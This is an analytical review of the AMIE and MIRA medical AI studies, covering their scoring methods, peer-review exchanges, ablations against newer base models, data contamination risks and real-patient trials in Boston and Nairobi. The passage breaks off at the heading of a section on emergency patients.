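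These are good arguments against treating a guideline as the final word, but they are weaker as an explanation of AMIE's results. If AMIE had followed guidelines when the patient needed something else, the specialists could have marked the plan as inappropriate, and they did so for only 2% to 5% of its plans. However, the scenarios were written with guidelines in mind, so they may have included few patients for whom the standard advice was wrong. A better test would include more of these patients, such as someone who can't afford the recommended drug or has twice stopped taking it because of side effects.

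Guidelines are also practical because they exist before the study begins, anyone can read them, and they apply equally to both sides. A grader without them has to rely on personal preference, which is hard for outsiders to check.

Ferber and colleagues had another reason to judge MIRA's new treatments by guidelines, since the alternative was old hospital records. Some of the Boston cases date from 2008, and recommended drugs have changed since. Hospitals also have their own lists of preferred drugs, and staff in an emergency may not record everything they give. The team therefore counted a new prescription as correct if current guidelines supported it, even when the Boston doctors had chosen another drug.

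A referee asked how the Boston doctors' own treatment would score by this standard. The team found that it generally agreed well with guidelines on intravenous fluids and pain relief, but less well on antibiotics. That is roughly what one would expect, since the care dates from 2008 to 2019 and the guidelines from 2020 or later. A system that copied the hospital's antibiotic choices would therefore have lost marks.

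### Scoring MIRA against one hospital's records

Jacko made almost the opposite complaint about MIRA to the one about AMIE, writing that several of MIRA's scores reward it for "reproducing recorded clinical behaviour" and not necessarily for the best care. This is true of the scores for test ordering, procedures and home medication, but not of those for the new treatments that the team scored against guidelines.

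Scores based on a record usually start with recall, the share of recorded items that the doctor or system also requested. A weakness of recall is that someone who requests every operation in the catalogue gets 100%. Topol reports that MIRA ordered 53.5% of the recorded procedures and the board-certified doctors ordered 38.3%, but MIRA could have scored higher just by ordering more procedures overall.

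A referee made this objection in the first round of review. Ferber and colleagues responded by adding precision, the share of requested items that appear in the record, and a measure called the Tversky distance. If m is the number of matching procedures, e the number of extra ones and o the number omitted, the distance is

1 − m / (m + αe + βo)

A distance of zero means a perfect match. The team set α, the weight on unnecessary procedures, to twice β, the weight on missed ones. For a given number of matches, one unnecessary procedure therefore counts as much as two missed ones. MIRA was still closer to the records than either group of doctors, which is good evidence that it wasn't just ordering more procedures. However, the distance measures only agreement with surgeons in Boston, whose decisions were probably sound but weren't the only reasonable ones.

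### The home medication score

A more basic problem with the home medication score was that doctors at first got no credit for writing "continue home meds". MIRA had instructions to list every drug, so for a patient who takes eight drugs at home, it would write eight lines and score eight out of eight. A doctor who used the shorthand for the same patient would score zero, despite meaning the same eight drugs.

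With the team's correction, this doctor also scores eight out of eight. The correction was right, but it removed only a small part of the original gap (94.6% against 5.1%), because the doctors had usually written neither the list nor the shorthand.

Relying on recall was a problem here too. The team at first declined to report precision, arguing that it would count a newly needed antibiotic as an error because the patient had not been taking it at home. In the second round, the referee pointed out that MIRA sometimes prescribed the same drug twice, which recall would never reveal. The team then checked every prescribed drug missing from the home list and counted it as an error unless it was appropriate new treatment. By this measure, MIRA's precision was 99.6%, and the doctors' was also close to 100%. Both rarely listed a home drug the patient was not taking, and they differed mainly in how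 many home drugs they recorded.

The same referee wrote that the board-certified doctors diverged from the record in 11.5% of decisions, even with credit for the shorthand. Either several treatments were acceptable, and the score penalized reasonable choices, or the simulation had not given the doctors enough information.

Ferber and colleagues rejected both explanations. They said that the doctors could get the full medication list from the patient agent, just as MIRA could, and that the team's manual check would have caught equivalent drugs under other names. They still thought the doctors had put urgent work first. They cited the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, as accepting that a "good faith effort" to list a patient's medications may be enough.

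The referee's figure of 11.5% for disagreement is puzzling, because doctors who record only 12.5% of home drugs disagree with the record on most drugs. The referee may have mistaken the share of drugs that matched for the share that did not. Ferber and colleagues did not question the figure in their reply.

The team's explanation is plausible, because what a patient takes at home is mostly a matter of fact. But some judgement is involved, and a doctor who deliberately leaves out a blood thinner before an operation loses a match just like one who forgets it. So it is fair that the team now treats the score as a measure of documentation and has moved it out of the main results.

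### GPT-4o as a judge of GPT-4o

The MIRA team used GPT-4o to score diagnoses, procedures and agreement with guidelines, and to put home medication into a standard form. GPT-4o also conducts MIRA's side of the conversation. A referee warned of "style-matching bias", meaning a model may give higher scores to answers phrased and argued like its own. In the first manuscript, a human had checked only GPT-4o's scoring of diagnoses.

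The referee suggested having clinicians or another company's model rescore 10% to 20% of the other cases. Ferber and colleagues chose clinicians, which was the better option because two language models may share the same biases. A board-certified physician reviewed a sample from every task that used an AI judge. Agreement was very high, and a surgeon agreed with all of the sampled decisions on whether two procedures were equivalent.

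The direction of the remaining errors matters more than their number. For diagnosis, the physician disagreed with the AI judge in 7 of 200 cases. If half of those 200 verdicts were on MIRA and half on doctors, and all seven errors either helped MIRA or hurt the doctors, MIRA's lead of nearly ten percentage points would be about seven points too large. Ferber and colleagues report that the errors showed no such pattern in any task. Seven errors are too few to rule out a slight bias, but a slight bias would not change the result much.

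Many of MIRA's scores did not come from an AI judge, whose ratings might depend on writing style. Ordinary software produced them by comparing the laboratory tests, scans, drug names and doses with the record. AMIE's main ratings also avoid this problem because human specialists gave them.

### Drug errors that the scores could miss

A treatment can match a guideline and still be dangerous for a particular patient, such as when someone with failing kidneys gets the recommended antibiotic at the wrong dose. One referee of the MIRA paper complained that none of the main scores in the first manuscript measured this kind of safety.

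That complaint led to the physician's review of MIRA's 468 drug orders for 56 patients. With access to each patient's full data, the physician looked for severe drug interactions, doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function, allergies, heart rhythm risks, unsafe opioid use, and duplicate orders. The physician found only duplicates and some unclear instructions. Topol says 99.8% of the orders were correct, which would mean one of the 468 was incorrect.

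This is a good result from a small sample, as a referee noted in the second round. When a check of n patients finds no cases of a problem, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For 56 patients that is about 5%, so the audit alone can't rule out severe interactions in one patient in 20.

Ferber and colleagues then extended part of the review to all 311 patients in the comparison with doctors. They checked the drugs that MIRA and the doctors had added for symptoms or other acute problems, and found no severe errors. By the same rule, this lowers the plausible maximum rate of such errors to about 1%. The most common questionable choice was an antibiotic for a patient with a blood clot in the lung who also had signs of infection, which is more cautious than careless. The team also reported that MIRA did not order two CT scans of the same body region for any of the 574 patients.

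An audit of the drugs MIRA prescribed won't show which drugs it should have ordered but didn't. Scores for guideline agreement are a better way to detect those omissions, and MIRA's were not perfect. The Financial Times reported that MIRA departed from best practice for a small share of patients, but that could still be a lot of people. In an emergency department with 200 patients a day, an error rate of 1% would affect two patients a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are and how often doctors make the same ones.

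### AMIE's latent reasoning errors

AMIE's scores could also miss mistakes that never reached the final plan, such as the irrelevant advice about heart attack and stroke for a patient with depression. When the physician referee asked how often such errors occur, Palepu and colleagues replied that they could not say. AMIE had produced at least four long records of its reasoning per conversation, about 1,200 in all, and they considered it impractical to have clinicians read them.

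This is a poor reason for giving no estimate. A random sample of 100 of the 1,200 records would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about ten percentage points, and more closely if errors are rare. The study already included around 1,800 specialist assessments (100 scenarios, three visits, two sides and three graders), so another 100 seems feasible, even if each takes longer.

The referee was not satisfied either, and wrote in the next round that if faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, it will "definitely" sometimes lead to a wrong one. Google answered that it had tried adding agents to criticise the reasoning and check the citations. These agents made AMIE slower and more expensive and improved the final plans only slightly. The team listed the problem among the paper's limitations and stated that AMIE is not ready for use with real patients.

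The specialists found a significant error in only 2% to 4% of AMIE's final plans, so the latent errors, however common, can't have caused more serious mistakes than that, at least among those the specialists noticed. But this limit applies only to the study's 100 scenarios. With less typical patients, the same faulty reasoning might affect the final plan more often.

Another referee accepted Google's answer, on the grounds that nobody can yet eliminate reasoning errors from language models, and hoped that releasing all the scenarios would help others study these errors. The release may not help much, because Google listed AMIE's conversations and final questionnaire answers but not the reasoning records, where the referee found the error.

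## Outdated base models and the source of the advantage

The language models in both systems were old when *Nature* published the papers. Google launched the AMIE study on 1 November 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which it had released that May. By June 2026, stronger models had replaced both Gemini 1.5 Flash and the two OpenAI models in MIRA. The Decoder pointed this out at the top of its article.

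Commentators drew two conclusions from the use of outdated base models. Topol expects newer models to do better, as does Oliver in a statement to the Science Media Centre. If so, the published scores understate what AI can now do. The Decoder and Xing suspect that a strong general model would do about as well without AMIE's specialised design. Both could be right. Doctors would then have to compare themselves with a better AI than the one studied, but that AI might not need AMIE's two agents or medical training.

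AMIE's design depended on a newer base model. The earlier, purely diagnostic AMIE ran on Google's PaLM 2, which could take in about 8,000 tokens at once. Palepu and colleagues told a referee that they had switched to Gemini 1.5 Flash mainly because it can take in 2 million. Without the extra capacity, the management agent could not have read whole guidelines.

### How Google took AMIE apart

In the first round of review, a referee pointed out that AMIE had gained a new base model, new training conversations and a second agent since the earlier study. The referee could not tell which of these changes had produced the ability to manage illness, and asked for ablations, which are experiments that remove or swap one part of a system to see what it contributes. The journal's editor repeated the request.

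Testing every version with actors and specialists would have taken a long time, so Google simulated the whole examination. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in June 2025, played the patient in all 100 scenarios, each with three visits. It also rated the results on 25 criteria covering history-taking, diagnosis and management.

Google tested three models: Gemini 1.5 Flash as released, the same model after Google's extra medical training (the one inside AMIE), and Gemini 2.5 Flash as released. Each model ran in four set-ups: with a simple prompt, with the dialogue agent's step-by-step reasoning, with the management agent, and with the reasoning and management agent together. One of the resulting 12 versions is the AMIE that the actors used.

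The table shows the percentage of 300 visits rated favourably, using figures from the supplement by Liévin and colleagues. "Scaffolding" here means both the step-by-step reasoning and the management agent.

| Criterion | 1.5 Flash alone | 1.5 Flash with scaffolding | AMIE (medical training and scaffolding) | 2.5 Flash alone | 2.5 Flash with scaffolding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks about family history | 64 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
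| Checks that the patient understands | 63 | 77 | 81 | 89 | 96 |
| Names the probable diagnosis | 88 | 91 | 92 | 96 | 95 |
| Monitors and adjusts treatment | 67 | 82 | 73 | 91 | 96 |
| Management plan is appropriate | 78 | 79 | 72 | 95 | 94 |
| Average of all 25 criteria | 83 | 89 | 87 | 97 | 98 |

### What the scaffolding added

The scaffolding raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's average by about six percentage points, and some gains were much larger. For example, the model asked about family history in 85% of visits with the scaffolding and 64% without it. The same scaffolding raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average by about one point.

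Changing the base model made a bigger difference than any of Google's additions. Gemini 2.5 Flash with only a simple prompt scored higher than the complete AMIE on 24 of the 25 criteria. The exception was asking about past illnesses, where AMIE scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.7%.

Google at first put these results in the supplement and barely discussed them in the paper. The referee who had requested them objected and asked, "Is AMIE already supplanted simply by newer versions of the base LLM?" Palepu and colleagues then revised their discussion to concede that the ablations "challenge the strict necessity" of some of the training and of the multi-agent design. They also told the referee that they saw their main contribution as the evaluation method, more than the particular system. Another referee concluded that newer base models were the primary source of the improvement, and thought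 the finding useful even if it made AMIE look less important.

The version of AMIE in the study had performed worse than an unmodified Google model in Google's simulation. On the day the paper came out, Schaekermann (2026), in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health conditions*, still described AMIE as Google's "best-in-class" research system for medical reasoning and conversation, which may be true of a later AMIE on a newer model.

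Palepu and colleagues offer two explanations for the scaffolding's shrinking benefit. Newer models work through a problem before answering even when they aren't told to, so scaffolding that forces them to do so adds less. Google had also tuned the scaffolding to the weaknesses of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and scaffolding built around the remaining weaknesses of Gemini 2.5 Flash might help more.

The scaffolding also adds fewer points to the newer model because a model that already scores 97% can gain three at most. It cut unfavourable ratings from 17.2% to 10.7% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fall of a little over a third, and from 3.4% to 2.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fall of a little under a third. The proportional benefit therefore hardly shrank. A harder set of cases, on which the newer model failed more often, would show whether the scaffolding still matters.

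This defence does not work for the management plans, which were the subject of the paper. The scaffolding barely changed how often the plans were appropriate, with a one-point rise on the older model and a one-point fall on the newer one. The older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 78% by itself, 79% with the scaffolding, and 72% when Google's medical training was added as well. The drop from 78% to 72% is small enough to be chance, but the results give no sign that AMIE's design improved the plans.

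With the same scaffolding, Gemini 1.5 Flash also scored higher without the medical training than with it on 18 of the 25 criteria, including all nine that describe management reasoning. Liévin and colleagues call this a trade-off. The training improved history-taking and some measures of diagnosis, but they suggest it may have made the model worse at following general instructions, which the agents rely on. They argue that the choice of model was reasonable because good conversation was essential for a study with actors. That is fair, especially since Google ran this ablation only after the study. But the ablation results mean that the medical training probably did not produce AMIE's lead in management.

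The Decoder wrote that the specialised set-up gave the older model the big boost that the study describes. This is accurate for history-taking and for explaining things to patients, but the boost in the study was mostly in the quality of plans, where the ablation showed no improvement from the set-up. The Decoder also credited the set-up with suppressing hallucinations (invented facts), which the ablation did not measure. Its closest criterion was whether the system explained things accurately, on which AMIE scored 96.7% and Gemini 1.5 Flash alone scored 98.3%.

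### How far to trust a simulated examination

Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the models being compared, and it also played the patient and judged the results. Language models tend to prefer their own writing, as Liévin and colleagues acknowledge when they describe a different automatic judge, so some of the newer model's lead may come from this bias. The bias is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 95% to 72% on management plans, or differences in scores for asking about family history, since whether a system asked is mostly a matter of fact.

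A bigger problem is that the automatic judge rated only 72% of AMIE's plans appropriate, even with neutral ratings counted as favourable, whereas the human specialists in the real study rated 95% to 98% appropriate. The conversations were different, since software had replaced the actors, but the gap is large enough to show that the judge's scores can't replace the specialists'.

No doctors took part in the simulation either. The two results are weak evidence that plain Gemini 2.5 Flash would beat the doctors by more than AMIE did, because specialists rated AMIE against the doctors, while software that disagreed with those specialists rated plain Gemini 2.5 Flash against AMIE. The specialists also rated so many of AMIE's third-visit plans appropriate that a newer model could raise that share by at most two percentage points.

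The simulation left out every criterion about guidelines because Google had not set up the judge to consult them. A separate test on the 20 practice scenarios covers this gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the management agent's plans with clinicians' reference plans and picked the better one. It preferred the plans from the simplest version of the agent 82% of the time. Making the agent reason in a fixed structure raised this to 84%, and adding four drafts and the guideline library raised it to 94%.

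Automatic judges favour text written by software, so the 82% does not show that the simplest version wrote better plans than clinicians. The rise to 94% is more informative, since all the versions share that advantage. But such judges also favour longer answers, and drafting makes the plans more comprehensive, so length may explain part of the rise. Google did not repeat this test in the later ablation with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unknown whether a newer model would still benefit from the guideline library. There is a stronger case for keeping the library than any other part of AMIE, because guidelines change after a model's training ends.

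### The drug test

Xing's remark that general models scored about as well as AMIE on one benchmark fits the results of RxQA, the paper's drug test. A referee had asked Google to compare AMIE with other leading models. Google did so on RxQA only, because licences on the scenario materials prevented it from running competitors' models through the simulated examination. A licence also prevented Google from testing outside models on the British half of RxQA.

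The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Closed" means without the drug information and "open" means with it.

| Test taker | US closed | US open | UK closed | UK open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary care physicians | 48.3 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.1 | 69.0 | 36.0 | 57.9 |
| AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.0 | 72.0 | 44.3 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1 | 74.7 | 58.4 | 62.2 |
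| AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 76.3 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.7 | 71.9 | – | – |
| o3 | 70.1 | 76.5 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 71.7 | 76.3 | – | – |

Each half has 300 questions, so every score has a margin of error of roughly five points. On the US questions without the material, AMIE's design added 11 points to Gemini 1.5 Flash's score but only one point to the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and newer model. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, with no medical design, did about as well as AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

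Palepu and colleagues added a sentence to the paper that calls these newer models "largely comparable" to the AMIE built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and The Decoder repeated the phrase. That description is too favorable to AMIE, because GPT-5 led that version by almost 13 points when the drug information was not available. With the information, GPT-5 led by four points, which could be chance.

Google's best reply is that AMIE had to find the right drug label in a collection, while the general models received it with each question. AMIE did as well as those models, so its search evidently worked. Such a search is useful in practice, where nobody knows beforehand which label matters. But it is also a fairly ordinary ability, and a developer could give a search tool to any of the other models.

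RxQA also seems better at separating weak models from strong ones than at ranking the strong ones. When given the drug information, five set-ups from two companies all scored between 74% and 77% on the US questions. Because these scores are so close, the remaining errors may be partly due to ambiguous questions or disputed answers.

### Gemini as author and candidate

Because Gemini 1.5 Flash drafted the RxQA questions and runs AMIE, a referee asked whether the questions might favor it. Palepu and colleagues agreed the concern was valid. They said that legal considerations had stopped them from using competitors' models to write questions, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had produced questions of much the same quality and style. They also pointed out that pharmacists had chosen the correct answers without knowing the model's preferred answers, and that GPT-5 and o3 also did well on the questions.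 The referee accepted this.

How Google selected the questions matters more than who wrote them. It kept only those that Gemini 1.5 Flash got wrong without the drug label and right with it. Suppose a teacher gives a class a test, then retests everyone on only the questions that one pupil got wrong. That pupil will probably do worse than equally good classmates. In the same way, the selection lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score when it answered without the label. Part of AMIE's 11-point gain over Gemini 1.5 Flash, its base model, may come from this selection, because AMIE's extra training made it answer somewhat differently.

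With the label, the selection instead favoured Gemini 1.5 Flash, and probably AMIE, over the doctors. The pharmacists' revisions weakened both effects. The selection does not seem to explain the doctors' lower score. Over all 600 questions, AMIE's advantage over them was about eight points both with and without the label, and it should have been clearly larger with the label if the selection had caused it.

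### General models against specialised products

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, also appeared in June 2026, in *Nature Medicine*. It compared two specialist products with general models and found that the general models did better, the reverse of what the Financial Times had suggested.

According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the products were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which both answer doctors' questions. The team compared them with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are much newer than any model in the AMIE or MIRA papers. The three tests used questions from the US medical licensing exam, open-ended medical conversations, and real questions from physicians.

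The general models came out ahead on all three tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on the licensing questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. It also gives scores for the conversations, where the gap was wider: 88.0% for GPT, 79.3% for Gemini, 77.0% for Claude, 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate. On the physicians' questions, the two products did about as well as the AI summaries that appear automatically in Google Search, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

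The economics blog added that the result was no surprise. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same pattern six months earlier with an older set of general models, so it was not limited to one generation of models.

One of the study's reviewers wrote that the first version had "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions, but that the basic observation might be "directionally correct". Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, calls the study contested. Spichak's larger complaint is that almost nobody has independently measured whether either kind of AI improves patient outcomes. That matters because, by the company's own estimate, 40% of physicians use OpenEvidence.

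The study also compares finished products, so it can't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of what the company built around it. A clinical tool might score badly because its specialised design is poor, or because it runs on an older or cheaper model. Google's ablation is better evidence on this point because it changed one thing at a time. The *Nature Medicine* results contradict the claim in the Financial Times for the two products and three tests that the study covered, but neither study shows that specialisation is useless.

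### Which parts of MIRA would last

Ferber and colleagues did not run an ablation like Google's, as The Decoder noted, so nobody can say how much of MIRA's 87.8% comes from GPT-4o and o1-preview and how much from the software around them. Some parts of that software would probably become outdated sooner than others.

The Plan tool, which hands the planning to o1-preview, is the most likely to become unnecessary. GPT-4o answers without first working through a problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the same weakness, which AMIE's step-by-step reasoning made up for. A newer model that can both converse and reason might not need a separate planner.

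Even a better model would need the other tools. It can't see a patient's potassium level unless software fetches it, and it can't book an operation unless the hospital's system accepts the request. The Decoder makes this argument and draws a comparison with programming, where even strong models work better when developers give them tools, context and memory. In their abstract, Ferber and colleagues say that an assistant for doctors has to work inside the health record, with controlled access to data and a defined set of permitted actions. MIRA's fixed lists of tests and procedures set such limits, and a hospital would want them at least as much with a stronger model.

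One of MIRA's referees criticized much of the first manuscript but praised its use of the FHIR standard as "a clear and practical path toward real-world integration". Another referee, a surgeon, doubted that anyone would sell MIRA as a complete replacement for the process from interview to admission, and thought its most useful parts were ordering drugs, ordering laboratory tests and helping a doctor think through a diagnosis. Ordering drugs and tests depends directly on the links to hospital software.

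Jorge Reis-Filho, a pathologist who commented on MIRA on the site OncoDaily, goes further and says the frontier lies in "framing, scaffolding, tools" and rigorous testing. Google's results count against this as a general rule, because a newer model improved AMIE more than its scaffolding did, but the claim is more plausible for MIRA. Reis-Filho adds that hospital infrastructure and reliable access to the models will matter as much as the models themselves. An ablation on a local test server could not measure the effect of infrastructure or access.

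An ablation of MIRA would take fairly little work, because the cases, the patient agent and the scoring software already exist and the doctors' answers could be reused. The team could replace GPT-4o with a newer model, run the cases again with and without the Plan tool, and compare each result with 87.8%. If the newer model did as well without Plan, hospitals could use a simpler system with fewer places for errors to arise.

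### Whether GPT-4o had seen the cases

Contamination may already affect MIRA's score and would also be a problem for any rerun. It occurs when test cases, or texts about them, are in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer rather than work it out. Valencia told the Science Media Centre that this is a typical and serious problem for systems trained on so much data. According to The Decoder, MIRA's developers concede that they can't rule out contamination for MIMIC-IV, which would make the measured accuracy an upper limit.

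Contamination would distort the comparison with doctors, because only MIRA could benefit from earlier exposure to the records. Contamination would have to account for 30 of MIRA's 273 correct diagnoses, or about one in nine, to erase its lead over the board-certified group.

It seems unlikely, though not impossible, that the model had seen the MIMIC-IV records in training. Researchers can download the dataset only after completing a training course and signing an agreement not to share the data, so the records should not be on the open web, although The Decoder calls them freely available. MIRA also received each record in pieces, one request at a time, rather than as a block of text that it might recognise.

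Unni suggested that the models may instead have been trained on published papers that use MIMIC-IV. These papers mostly describe thousands of patients in aggregate, so a model would learn more about what is common in the Boston hospital than about a particular patient's diagnosis. Unni thought that even this might not matter much, because many real cases resemble earlier ones, but warned that not all do. The best check would be to run MIRA on records from a hospital that has never shared its data. If accuracy stayed near 88% on the same eight diseases, contamination would no longer be a serious explanation.

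This problem affects AMIE's main study less, because clinicians wrote the scenarios for that study and Google had not published them when it ran the tests.

### Who can repeat the studies

Valencia noted that MIRA is open-source and AMIE is not, and concluded that AMIE's results are not something "we can ultimately rely on". The two systems do differ in openness, but by less than this comparison suggests.

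MIRA's code is now on GitHub, where anyone can read how the tools and the patient agent work. It was not there during the first round of review, and one referee called the system a "black box" for that reason. But the underlying models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, belong to OpenAI, and outsiders can use them only for as long as the company offers them. When a referee asked how the new AMIE compared with the old one, Palepu and colleagues replied that they could not test Google's PaLM 2 in the simulation, partly because their systems no longer supported it. An exact repeat of a study on a commercial model may become impossible within a few years, even for the company that made the model.

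Google has not released AMIE's trained model or all of its training data, citing commercial reasons. It has published the prompts, the US half of RxQA and a description of the methods, which it says are enough for others to build something similar on an open model. The referee who had asked for the ablations disagreed and found it very hard to learn from the technical work with what was available.

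Outsiders cannot exactly rebuild AMIE's medical training, but the ablation makes this look less important, because the training lowered AMIE's scores for management in the simulation. The agents and their prompts are public. An outside team could combine them with a current model, or use the current model alone, and might well end up with a better system than the one in the study. So Valencia is right that nobody can independently confirm AMIE's results, but other researchers can still test the broader claim that an AI of this kind manages illness as well as doctors do.

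Google responded to the referee who had found AMIE slow and compared it to a medical student. It blamed the slowness on shared research servers and said that dedicated hardware would fix it. This is believable, and the slowness has little bearing on AMIE's medical ability. Palepu and colleagues accepted that AMIE's questioning may sometimes resemble that of a trainee working systematically through a list, but replied that the actors and specialists had preferred its conversations to the doctors'.

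The ablation suggests how both could be true. Several of its criteria measure whether the system took a family history, a medication history and a history of past illnesses. A system that asks every patient about all of these will score well. Google's training raised the share of visits in which Gemini 1.5 Flash asked about family history from 64% to 82%, before any scaffolding was added. An experienced doctor might skip that question for a patient with a sprained ankle, and lose the mark. The referee was looking for questions that narrow down the diagnosis, which these criteria don't measure.

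No rerun of either study with a 2026 model appears to have been published, so Oliver's and Topol's expectation is still a prediction, though a well-supported one. Google has agreed to release all 120 scenarios and AMIE's work on them, which should make a rerun easier. The file it gave the referees is 2,483 pages long and also comes as a spreadsheet, which suits automatic testing. But future models may train on this material, and on the public half of RxQA. A team that wants to test a later model on cases it has not trained on will need to write new scenarios and find new doctors to work through them.

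## Evidence from real patients and the question of replacing doctors

Nearly all the experts who commented on MIRA and AMIE asked for studies with real patients. Xing told the Science Media Centre that AMIE had already been tested in one, in which doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective care plans than AMIE did. Xing objected that the *Nature* paper "goes back to a fully simulated setting" without addressing this result.

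### AMIE with 100 patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the study Xing had in mind. It ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose records supplied MIRA's cases.

Each patient had booked an urgent appointment about a single complaint. Up to five days beforehand, they described the complaint to AMIE in a text chat, and AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary, then saw the patient as usual. AMIE gave advice but did not treat anyone. It also wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers kept for comparison and did not show to patients or doctors.

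One hundred patients completed the chat, and the analysis covers the 98 who then saw a doctor. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer, so the group was probably easier to handle than the clinic's usual patients.

A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or AMIE's advice looked harmful. No physician had to stop any of the 100 chats. Supervisors added a remark three times, once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. This is encouraging, but the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. Few clinics could afford to have a doctor watch each conversation in addition to the doctor who reads it later.

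AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Three physicians worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks after the visit. This standard was not fully independent of AMIE, because the treating doctor was meant to have AMIE's list before the appointment. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE was scored against a medical opinion that it might have influenced. It did slightly better in those cases than in the rest, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

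The team used software to put AMIE's and the doctors' management plans into the same format. Three physicians then rated the plans for each case without being told which was which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but the doctors' plans scored significantly higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness. The blinding was imperfect, since the raters were right about 70% of the time when they guessed which plan was AMIE's.

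The doctors also had much more information than AMIE, which had only the chat. They could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript. If a patient has been coughing for a week, for example, a doctor who hears clear lungs can suggest waiting, but a chatbot that can't listen to the chest has more reason to propose an X-ray. Brodeur and colleagues argue that AMIE's limited information probably led it to consider more diseases, which made its plans less practical and more expensive. The doctors' plans were better value, but the study can't show whether this would still be true if AMIE had the same information.

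### Whether Xing's complaint is fair

Xing is right that the clinic study came out before the *Nature* paper, but Google began the paper's simulated study in November 2024 and released a preprint in March 2025, a month before the clinic study started. So Google did not switch to actors after a disappointing result with patients.

The team had time to take the clinic results into account, since Liévin and colleagues cite them in their supplement. They report that no chat had to be stopped and that the plans were of similar quality, with no significant difference in appropriateness or safety. But this passage leaves out practicality and cost, the two measures on which the doctors did better. Xing's complaint is fair here, because a reader would conclude that AMIE's plans matched the doctors' on everything the raters assessed.

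These two measures were especially relevant because Google had not selected AMIE's design for either. When the team compared possible versions of the management agent, its automatic judge scored plans in nine categories. Two of these rewarded detail, and none covered cost or practicality. The version used in the Boston clinic ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and later on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both newer than the model in the *Nature* study, so an outdated base model doesn't explain the result there.

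### An AI adviser in Nairobi

One of MIRA's referees wrote in the peer review file that health AI had moved on to more realistic tests, such as AMIE's study with actors, "or even better towards real world deployments like OpenAI's Penda Health work". Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree.

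*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult in 39,849 visits to 15 of these clinics. The tool uses GPT-4o, the model that conducts MIRA's conversations, but has a much smaller role than MIRA. It checks the officer's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but can ignore the advice.

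Independent physicians reviewed notes from visits with and without the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The reduction in diagnostic errors meant that about one in every 18 visits avoided such an error. However, the reviewers could judge only what was written down, and the tool prompts officers to write more complete notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

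Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a randomised trial of the tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, on 26 June 2026, nine days after the *Nature* papers. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group.

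These raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, but they are misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, for example, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and only 90 saw one with it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. That range corresponds to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

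The trial did find better notes, with reviewers more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate. NIHR Birmingham BRC, an English research centre where some of the trial's authors work, put this result in the headline of *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The opening sentence adds that short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. Both statements are accurate. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so better decisions had little room to improve the main result.

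Michigan Public (2026) reported in July on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have missed it. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show how a clinician and the tool can work together, since the tool receives only what the officer types and can't listen to a patient's chest.

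### Second opinions on real emergency patients

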